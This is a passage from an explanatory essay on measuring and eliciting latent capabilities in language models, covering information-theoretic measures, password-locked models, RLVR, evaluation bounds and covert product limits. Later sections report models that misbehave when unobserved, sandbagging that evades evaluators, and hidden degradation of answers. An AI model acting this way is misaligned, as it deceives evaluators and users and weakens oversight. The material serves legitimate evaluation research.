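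After post-training, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits made little difference, because the models already scored close to their best. The choice of test may partly explain this, since the developers of both model families had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled place to draw the line between a superficial change and a deep one, so they publish the whole curve of program length against score. Each point gives only an upper bound on the length needed to reach that score, because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

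The measured size of the change needed to draw out a capability depends heavily on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has over 7 billion parameters, by adjusting only 13 numbers. They fixed the rest of the update in advance, setting some parts at random and deriving others from the existing weights. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the model's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, it rose to 83%. With 120 adjustable numbers, the scores were 95% and 84% respectively.

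Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward carries little information that isn't useful. A worked solution contains many details of wording, and nothing in it marks which ones matter. A reward based only on whether the answer is right carries at most one bit.

Their result also shows that "the information added" can mean either the size of the update or the information used to find it. The update is thirteen 16-bit numbers, or 208 bits. To find them, the researchers went through 7,500 problems three times with four samples per problem. That produced 90,000 rewards and so up to 90,000 bits, which is up to about 400 times the size of the update. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because another evaluation that Morris and colleagues also list gives the model's score before this training as 88.2% instead of 76%. Part of the improvement may have been a matter of format.

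### Excess description length

Program length measures the help in its finished form. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead look at how a model improves during training. They aim to distinguish elicitation from teaching, which means training that gives a model a capability it lacked. They note that a latent capability and an absent one can look the same before training, because the model fails in both cases.

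Their measure uses the loss, which for a single question is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the right answer. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability has a loss of 1 bit. One that puts about 93% on the right answer has a loss of 0.1 bits.

To see why these are bits of information, suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so that the more probable an answer is under the model, the fewer bits it takes. After each answer, both train their copies on it. The total number of bits Alice sends is the sum of the losses on the answers, each measured just before they train on that answer.

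Some of that cost never goes away. Even after training, new questions of the same sort will cost Bob an average of $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits each, where $\theta^*$ stands for the final weights. Excess description length, or EDL, is what remains after subtracting this from each of the $n$ examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\bigr].$$

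Here $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before the model trains on example $i$. If training takes several passes through the data, the losses come from the first pass only, because Alice sends each answer once.

Two hypothetical models each go through 100 yes-or-no items, starting with a loss of 1 bit and ending with a loss of 0.1. The first model's loss falls to 0.1 after two examples, while the second's falls linearly over all 100.

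| | Quick model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Final test loss | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Bits that Alice sends | 2 × 1 + 98 × 0.1 = 11.8 | about 55 |
| Cost that remains, 100 × 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| EDL | 1.8 bits | about 45 bits |

An evaluator who compared the models only before and after training would find no difference between them. But the slow model took in about 25 times as much information to reach the same performance. The quick model could probably more or less do the task already and needed to learn what the task was.

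But a small EDL is not enough for that conclusion. Suppose training had stopped after ten items. The quick model's EDL would still be 1.8 bits, while the slow model's would be only about 0.5 bits, because its loss would have fallen only to 0.91 and it would have learned hardly anything. We therefore have to compare EDL with how much the model improved, or see how it changes with more data. Between ten items and 100, EDL per item falls from 0.18 to 0.018 bits for the quick model and rises from about 0.05 to 0.45 bits for the slow one. Donoway and colleagues take the fall as the signature of elicitation and the rise as the signature of teaching.

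### Why one example can be enough

The same paper uses several toy models to explain the trends. In one, the learner starts with a set of possible rules, and a single example eliminates all but one. A pre-trained model given "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably continue with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It may be capable of all three, but the prompt doesn't specify which is wanted.

Say there are eight such rules, equally likely, and each gives a different answer to the first question. The right answer then has a probability of 1/8, so its loss is 3 bits, and seeing it leaves only one possible rule. If that rule never fails, every later answer is correct, the final loss is zero and the EDL is 3 bits. The rule may be enormously complicated, but 3 bits are enough because they only have to pick it out of the eight, and describing it could take far more.

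Donoway and colleagues go too far when they extend this to labels with only two values. By a standard result of information theory, the average information from a label can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit here, but their discussion suggests that it could. If one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and seven predict "no", a "yes" gives 3 bits but comes up only one time in eight. A "no" rules out a single rule and gives about 0.2 bits, so the average is just over half a bit. The argument about elicitation still holds, because a model that already has the rules can get a great deal of use out of one bit.

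Teaching follows a different pattern when a task has many separate parts. If a task consists of $K$ facts and each training example shows one at random, the first few examples help with only a few test questions. As the model covers more of the facts, each example helps with more of the test, and EDL per example rises. It peaks at around $1.79K$ examples, or 179 for a task with 100 facts, and then falls because most further examples repeat facts the model has already seen.

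Learning a format can make the early part of the curve look like elicitation whether or not the ability is there. If the answers in the training data always take the form "The answer is 12", a model can cut its loss a lot within a few examples by learning the first three words, without getting any better at arithmetic. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. As a check in the other direction, random labels should produce an EDL of about zero, because memorising them doesn't help a model on new questions.

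The main weakness of EDL is that it depends on the training algorithm. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same model and data can give a higher EDL, because the loss falls more slowly on the first pass. So the slow model in the table might be the quick one trained with badly chosen settings. A large improvement with a small EDL shows that little information was enough, whatever the algorithm, but with a large EDL, the ability may have been missing or the training may have been inefficient. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and it measures how well a model predicts answers, not how it does so.

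### How much training real models need

In an earlier study, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained only a limited number of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. If a model scored 40% before full fine-tuning and 80% after it, a restricted version that scored 60% would have closed half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across model families, sizes and kinds of task.

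The parameters had not been chosen for their importance, so it is hard to believe that so few of them stored a new skill. However, the measure takes full fine-tuning as its ceiling, so closing 95% of the gap means less where full fine-tuning brings out only part of what a model can do.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several model families and to tasks that include arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. In another experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured EDL on the target task. Teaching the skill first cut the information required by a factor of 10 to 100 and reversed the trend in EDL per example, from the one typical of teaching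 to the one typical of elicitation. This experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect because the researchers had added the missing skill themselves, whereas in most other experiments they can only infer from the results whether the model had it.

The same small set of training examples can draw out reasoning in one model and fail to in another. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples improved. All three received the same amount of training, so the difference came from the models. The smaller ones presumably learned to write text that looked more like R1's without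 being able to do the reasoning.

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights without using any outside answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pre-trained model label a set of examples itself. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and searches for a set with no contradictions, in which the model can predict each label from the others. It then fine-tunes the model on that set. On judging whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, and on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the resulting model did as well as one trained on the correct labels. Prompting alone had often been no better than guessing. The researchers supplied the questions, the wording of the task and a rule about contradictions, but the knowledge of which answers were right can only have come from the model.

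They also built a task on which the method was bound to fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model had no way of knowing this, and its accuracy was no better than chance. A model that can read a poem can surely notice the word "sun", so a one-line instruction would probably have been enough. That instruction would have supplied a fact about somebody's taste, not a skill, even though the information had to come from outside. Information about which task somebody wants and information about how to do it are both measured in bits, so a bit count can't be used to distinguish them.

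### Hidden tendencies

Developers also want to know what a model is inclined to do. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) adapts restricted training to this question. It focuses on behaviours that a model is capable of but shows only in circumstances an auditor may not think to test.

Their method fine-tunes the model on a few hundred examples of an unwanted behaviour, updating only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. An AI judge then scores how strongly the behaviour shows up on new prompts. The researchers divide this score by the score from training all the parameters, and call the ratio recovered elicitability. If the tendency was already present, training with a small $p$ should recover most of the full-training score.

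Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that led the model to falsely claim it had run code, but none that led it to lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and updated 5% of the added weights. Recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

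Nobody can be sure what tendencies a commercial model has, so the researchers also built models with known ones. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the models' instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. For instance, one flattered users who reasoned badly, and another left out warnings about obvious risks. Five control models behaved well throughout. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the misbehaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, but none distinguished the misbehaving models from the controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five cases.

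The result depends on choosing the right fraction. With too few parameters, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears. The best range also varied. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model that tends to express distress in long conversations, needed 15% to 25% of the added parameters before it stood out from two other models. An auditor also needs examples of the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real case.

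Qwen could learn to lash out when all the added parameters were used, and it was presumably capable of it from the start, so these results don't show that it is unable to. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the method measures how readily a model attempts something, not how well it does when it tries. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence about capability, and it would be a mistake to group these results with the arithmetic experiments as if they measured the same thing.

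### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The distinction is hardest to apply to the training that produced today's reasoning models, in which a program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training and found that the trained ones did better on a single try but worse when both got many tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model better at producing solutions already within its reach, without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could add them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this conclusion with evidence that training changes the final choice of output but not the internal representation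 of arithmetic errors. The best counterargument is in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). During training, some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when the model makes real gains. That alone is weak evidence of new capability, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will usually fail 256 times in a row, and the untrained model would have solved some of these problems with more tries. But when the researchers used only updates from problems with no success in eight tries, the share of difficult test problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) rose above the original model's, which is stronger evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened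 existing internal features, but that 13 others appeared only during the same run. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models rely on what they can already do and improve mostly on easy problems, while learning the hard ones extends their range but makes them forget some easy ones.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the budget is explicit. With one sample per question and only prompting as other help, training raises $L_B$ by a lot. With 256 samples and a reliable checker, training may raise $L_B$ slightly or even lower it. Both statements can be true of the same pair of models. Researchers still disagree about whether training can produce solutions that the original model would not have found with any practical number of samples. The 2026 results suggest that it can, at least when it concentrates on problems the model keeps failing.

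### Two kinds, or two ends of a scale

Donoway and colleagues lean towards the view that elicitation and teaching differ in kind. Besides the opposite trends in EDL, they cite what happens when they restrict the number of trainable parameters. The model starts to fall behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and at least 1 bit per parameter for teaching. They think a difference this large suggests a fundamental distinction, though they call the thresholds empirical and have no theory that predicts them.

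Their own intervention suggests that the difference between teaching and elicitation is one of degree. If teaching a model one component of a task turns the task from a case of teaching into a case of elicitation, then teaching half of that component should leave it somewhere in between. A model may have learned multiplication tables but not how to carry digits, or it may carry correctly with three digits but make mistakes with eight. Experiments that start with capabilities a model clearly has or clearly lacks will produce two clusters even if there is a continuum between them. The curves of length against score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues plotted show no obvious break between the two kinds of change.

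The information and resources needed to produce an ability therefore seem to lie on a scale, and any cut-off is a convention. But selecting a procedure that the network can already carry out is still different from building all or part of a new one. A single training run can do both, as the 13 new features suggest, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributed to the improvement. For most models, nobody can yet answer that by looking at the weights. Someone who calls an ability latent can at least state how much help was enough to bring it out. For example, others can check the claim that Olmo3-32B could solve 72% of a set of school mathematics problems with half a kilobyte of help.

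## What tests show and what failed tests leave open

Nobody can look up $L_B$, the best score a model could reach within an elicitation budget $B$. People find out what a model can do by trying methods, and by any given date they have tried only some of them. Expressed capability is the best score among the methods tried so far. If $M_t^g$ is the set of methods within the budget that a group $g$ has tried by date $t$, then

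$$E_t^g(\theta, \tau) = \max_{m \in M_t^g} \mathrm{score}_\tau(\theta, m).$$

That group's elicitation gap is $L_B - E_t^g$. For a fixed model, $L_B$ is constant and $E_t^g$ can't fall, because it is the best result so far. The gap therefore can't grow, but its size is unknown while it is open. Later discoveries can show how large it must at least have been. Kojima and colleagues got at most 22.7% on MultiArith from text-davinci-002 with prompts that didn't encourage it to reason, and a longer prompt later reached 82.0%. Neither prompt contained solved examples, so for a budget of such prompts, the gap at the time of the 22.7% result was at least 59 points.

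The best measured score can also be too high. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%, on a test of 100 questions. If luck affects each score independently, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 59%. Rerunning the top-scoring prompt on new questions removes this upward bias.

### Whose best score

Different groups try different methods. Suppose four groups have tested the same model on a set of programming exercises by 1 June, and in July a researcher publishes a method with which the model scores 55%.

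| Group | Best score on 1 June | Best score after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 62% | 62% |
| Outside evaluator | 48% | 55% |
| Public | 35% | 55% |
| Attacker working in secret | 70% | 70% |

The published result is news to the public and the outside evaluator, but the developer had already scored higher. Only the attacker knows about the 70% result. Whether a result surprises people also depends on what they expected, which may differ from their own best score. A developer that has reached 62% but expects better scaffolds to reach 80% won't be surprised by 70%.

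*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) calls a capability "hidden" from a developer or auditor if some reasonable prompt brings it out but that party doesn't know which one. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term "capability overhang" when the AI research community as a whole doesn't realise what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's own result is a lower bound on what the model can do, and that outsiders can beat it with a better scaffold, more computing power or different hunches about the model's strengths.

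People also differ in their access to a model. Someone with the weights can fine-tune it, while someone using a website can only change the input. Comparing two groups' gaps therefore requires using the same $B$ for both, even if one group can't use all of it.

### What a model does by default

A model's default behaviour is what it typically outputs when people ask ordinary questions in an ordinary way. This is the model's result under only one method, so it can be far below $E_t^g$. Default behaviour can also get worse when a developer rewrites the instructions inserted before the user's message, whereas $E_t^g$ is a record and does not fall.

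In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) gave three commercial models ten scenarios, such as a looming deadline, and asked for either a short story or practical advice. None of the 300 outputs solved the problem by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of trials. The study was small, one person labelled all the outputs, and listing miraculous endings is easier than writing a story around one. Still, the lack of miraculous solutions in the 300 outputs does not show that the models were unable to mention one.

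### Why a success proves more than a failure

One method that reliably brings out a latent capability is enough to prove that a model has it, but proving that the model lacks it would require every method within the budget to fail, including methods nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

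Failures still count for something, and we can calculate how much. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain capability, and that each attempt would reveal a real capability 60% of the time. Let $f_n$ be the probability that a model with the capability fails $n$ attempts in a row. A model without it fails every time, so by Bayes' rule

$$\Pr(\text{capable} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.5 f_n}{0.5 f_n + 0.5} = \frac{f_n}{1 + f_n}.$$

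If the attempts are independent, $f_3 = 0.4^3 = 0.064$, and the probability after three failures is about 6%.

But attempts are often not independent. All three might be prompts, for example, when the task needs a tool. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no attempt of this kind could work. To keep the average at 60%, each attempt must succeed six times in seven in the remaining 70% of cases, which gives

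$$f_n = 0.3 + 0.7 \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^n.$$

Now $f_3$ is about 0.302, and the probability that the model has the capability is still 23%.

| Failures | Independent attempts | 30% chance that none could work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 23.9% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 23.1% |

Both assumptions give the same probability after one failure. In the right-hand column, further failures of the same kind hardly lower it. If a fourth attempt of a different kind also failed, the probability would fall from 23% to 11%, assuming that attempt had a 60% chance of success whatever stopped the first three.

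A single success is much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose a model without the capability would pass 2% of the time because of leaked answers or a faulty scoring rule. One success would then raise the evaluator's probability that the model has the capability from 50% to about 97%.

These numbers are invented, and the 30% is the hardest to replace with a real one. Researchers need models whose capabilities they already know to measure how often a method misses a capability.

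### Capabilities that researchers hid themselves

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which are trained to hide a known capability unless the prompt contains a password. For each task, they fine-tuned a fairly strong model to give good answers to prompts with the password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. The locked model's score with the password shows what it can do, and the researchers tried to match that score without using the password.

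| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Good examples needed to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one for most of the ability |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one for most of the ability |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Few, but the score stayed below the target |
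| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

Multiple-choice questions perhaps needed more examples because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On code explanations, the model probably could not imitate the reference answers well. When the researchers replaced those with answers from the strong model that had supplied the hidden ability, the score came very close to the target.

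Examples from one locked area also unlocked other areas, even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. Examples from an area they had never locked did not work well.

Poor examples limited how well the locked models performed. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as examples, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and more examples did not close the gap. The researchers note that this weakens some real safety tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.

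The researchers also tried training without good examples, using only a check on whether each answer was right. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and then trained on the best 64 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability on code and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics because the locked models were imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. A model that solves 5% of problems produces about 32 correct solutions in a round of 640 attempts, but one that solves 0.1% produces none in more than half of its rounds.

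*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's hidden states while it runs. It tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher type made by circuit-breaking, which trains the model's hidden states away from those it would need to answer well. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both types, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

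A year later, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got steering to work on some of the same released models. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to a hidden state $h$ along some direction $v$. Le and colleagues instead replaced the state's coordinate along $v$ (a vector of length 1) with $t^*$, the value it has when the model answers properly:

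$$h \mapsto h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v.$$

In one locked model with 1.5 billion parameters, this coordinate was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As Le and colleagues raised it, accuracy stayed low until the coordinate reached a threshold near 31, about 61% of the way to the unlocked value, and then jumped. Setting it to zero recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy, because zero is below the threshold. Setting it to the unlocked value recovered nearly all.

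The method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy across eleven of the study's own locked models. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B, and it did not work at all on circuit-broken models.

The comparison with fine-tuning is not quite fair, because Le and colleagues found $v$ and $t^*$ for the password-locked models by recording hidden states with the password in the prompt. An evaluator looking for a capability that nobody has seen has no such recording. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) also rely on a comparison with honest answers in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They compared models told to answer correctly with the same models told to answer wrongly, and switched off the attention heads (components that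 pass information between tokens) whose connections to related heads had weakened most. This recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly.

Still, "steering fails" turned out to be true only of the kinds of steering that people had tried by 2025.

### Do hidden capabilities resemble undiscovered ones?

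Nobody trained text-davinci-002 to hide its arithmetic ability, but Greenblatt and colleagues studied models that were trained to hide abilities, because they knew of few natural cases. They list several ways the two may differ. A password works like a switch, while an undiscovered capability may depend on its context in much more complicated ways. Their strong models had also received extra training on the task, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to elicit. And the locked models were imitating weak but genuine attempts at the task, whereas a model that never attempts it would give reinforcement learning less to reinforce.

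All three differences would make a hidden capability easier to recover than an undiscovered one. To test how much it mattered that the lock was added late, the researchers trained small networks from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock was there from the start as when fine-tuning added it later. The difference is modest, but these networks had only 18 million parameters.

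Even artificial ways of hiding a capability can differ from one another. Le and colleagues found that a direction fitted on school science questions also recovered knowledge about hazardous subjects, as long as the same kind of training had hidden both. But hiding a capability by prompt, by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning produced three different directions. Neither the prompt direction nor the fine-tuning direction recovered capabilities hidden by the other method. Undiscovered capabilities probably do not all resemble one of these cases.

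In one respect, undiscovered capabilities may be easier to bring out than the ones hidden in these experiments, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. A single sentence was enough to bring one out in text-davinci-002. On balance, though, we learn more about a method from these experiments when it fails. If a method misses a capability that researchers know the model has, it can presumably miss others, but if it finds the capability, the test may just have been easy. The experiments also can't cover capabilities that nobody has seen a model use, because researchers need a known score to compare with.

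### When a failed test says something about risk

A developer who finds no dangerous capability in a test usually wants to conclude that the model will be safe in use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what that conclusion requires. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (deliberate security holes) that a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then builds a similar task for the test, gets the model to do as well as possible on it, and extrapolates from the result to real use.

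Part of the risk comes from people who might get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Redwood Research thinks this part is fairly simple to assess, because it depends on whether the developer's red team, the people hired to attack the system, is at least as good as the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors would probably do better than lone terrorists. They can't match everyone who will ever publish a better scaffold, but a developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as methods improve.

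After release, a model may receive inputs that bring out a capability the tests did not, without anybody intending it. Developers can try to rule this out by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task and testing it again. If the model still fails, that is evidence that it lacks the capability only if any underperformance on the test questions also occurs on the training examples, training penalises it, and the improvement carries over to the test and then to real use.

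Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the model was never trained on it directly. One of the tasks might be to cooperate secretly with another AI system, an ability that a model could have a particular reason to hide.

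Training penalises underperformance only if the examples are better than the model's own work, or if the graders can recognise better work. Even examples from human experts may not be good enough. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so an agent trained to copy people might give up a strategy that suits it. The answers from Llama 7B had a similar effect in the password experiments.

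Penalizing underperformance during training may also fail to remove it. If the underperformance comes from a simple rule, such as a habit of refusing, training on a few examples should remove it, and the password experiments mostly support this. But rare underperformance has little effect on the training loss, and reinforcement learning cannot reward a good strategy that the model never tries. Redwood Research suggests having people propose strategies and check that the model carries them out competently.

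Some developers rely on prompts alone, using a "helpful-only" version of the model trained to comply with all requests. They then have to list the reasons it might still underperform, such as a leftover aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating human limitations, and argue that the training removed each of them. Redwood Research says that how well any of this works is a "messy empirical question", and accepts that companies can make simplifying assumptions for now if they state and justify them.

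### Underperforming on purpose

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can instruct or train a model to do this, or the tendency may arise unintentionally in training. When Redwood Research published its essay, it thought targeted sandbagging was unlikely because models were barely capable of the necessary reasoning. That assumption is no longer safe, because Niyigaba and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to.

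In the calculation above, let $s$ be the probability that a capable model would hide the capability no matter what this evaluator tries. Then $f_n$ can't fall below $s$, and the probability that the model is capable can't fall below $s/(1+s)$. That floor is 23% if $s$ is 0.3, and 44% if $s$ is 0.8. If $s$ is 1, the probability stays at the original 50% however many attempts fail. More capable models are probably also better at hiding capabilities, so failures may be least informative about the models that matter most.

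*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a model makes every distinction between inputs that the evaluator makes, it can answer as though it could not make any finer ones. But a model can't fake a distinction that it is unable to make, because it must answer the two inputs in the same way, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice if the test includes both. It follows that no test of behaviour can detect a model that imitates a weaker one exactly.

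The theorem assumes that the model can compute the imitation, which Mahran treats as a separate capability, so it shows what is possible in principle, not what current models can do. It also applies only to a fixed model, and fine-tuning may stop the model from hiding anything. In the password experiments, a locked model could look much like Pythia-1B to anyone without the password, but fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to end the imitation.

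Evaluators can also look for odd patterns in a model's scores. According to Redwood Research, a model that underperforms on only a few tasks may stand out by doing badly on easy problems while solving hard ones. If it underperforms on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to remove the behavior. But van der Weij and colleagues, cited by Mahran, fine-tuned models to imitate roughly the whole pattern of a weaker model's scores, so a normal-looking pattern does not rule out sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights has exposed sandbagging in some models, though Le and colleagues found that it failed on all eleven of their password-locked models.

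### Old models and weak methods

A failure reported in published research may come from a different model than the one readers have in mind. For *Frontier Lag* (first posted in May 2026, revised in September), Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They compared the most capable model in each paper with the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

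The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text said when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date about 180 days before publication for the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical lag may therefore be much smaller than 10.45 points, but Gringras and Salahshoor found a lag under every assumption they tried.

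A lag of this kind is not an elicitation gap, because an older model has different weights. Its failure is weak evidence of what a newer model can do. Weak methods are a separate problem, since they lower $E_t^g$ for the tested model itself. Many papers don't give enough detail for readers to judge whether the methods were weak. Of the full texts that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Of those that tested models able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether the models had any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general.

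Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers that report failures used older models than papers that report successes, and found no evidence that they did. They did not repeat any of the studies with newer models or better methods, so nobody knows how many of the negative conclusions would change.

### Blocks that look like inability

A content filter can also mask an ability, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the filter will blame the model.

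Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. The card disclosed that Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models, such as building pre-training pipelines or designing chips. Willison (2026) quoted the passage and linked to a complaint by Jonathon Ready titled "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would still answer such requests, but less well and without notifying users. Its filters for cybersecurity and biology were visible to users.

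Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said they would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Anthropic apologised within about a day of the release and said it would make the limits visible.

The 0.03% is an average over all users, but a test of how well the model can develop AI systems would consist almost entirely of the requests that Anthropic had limited. An evaluator could have run such a test many times and got poor results every time for the same hidden reason, as in the right-hand column of the table of failures. Anthropic reversed the policy so quickly that it probably affected few published evaluations.

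Visible filters can also distort test scores, but evaluators can partly correct for them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Fable 5's filters either refused a flagged question or sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

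Neither figure measures Fable 5's own accuracy. If both come from the same set of answers, Opus 4.8 supplied about 38 of the 93 percentage points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the questions. It earned its 55.56% on the remaining 62% or fewer, so it was right at least 89% of the time when it answered. We don't know how it would have done on the refused questions, which may have been harder or easier.

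When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a temporary withdrawal, it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* that users would be notified whenever a request was blocked and passed to Opus 4.8. With these notices, evaluators can at least exclude answers that came from another model. They could not have excluded answers deliberately weakened by the hidden limits, because those would have looked like Fable 5's best attempts.

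## Whether anything but knowledge changes after release

When somebody gets a released model to do what its first testers could not, a common verdict is that the model could do it all along and people have only now found out. The verdict rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The weights were the same at release and at the later demonstration.
2. What a model can do depends only on its weights and on a fixed range of admissible conditions.
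3. The new method lies within that range.

If all three are true, the capability was there at release. In the notation of elicitation budgets, $\theta$ and $B$ are the same at both dates and the new method $m$ costs no more than $B$, so

$$L_B(\theta, \tau) \ge \mathrm{score}_\tau(\theta, m)$$

held on the day of release as much as on the day of the demonstration. What went up was $E_t^g$, the best result that a group had reached so far.

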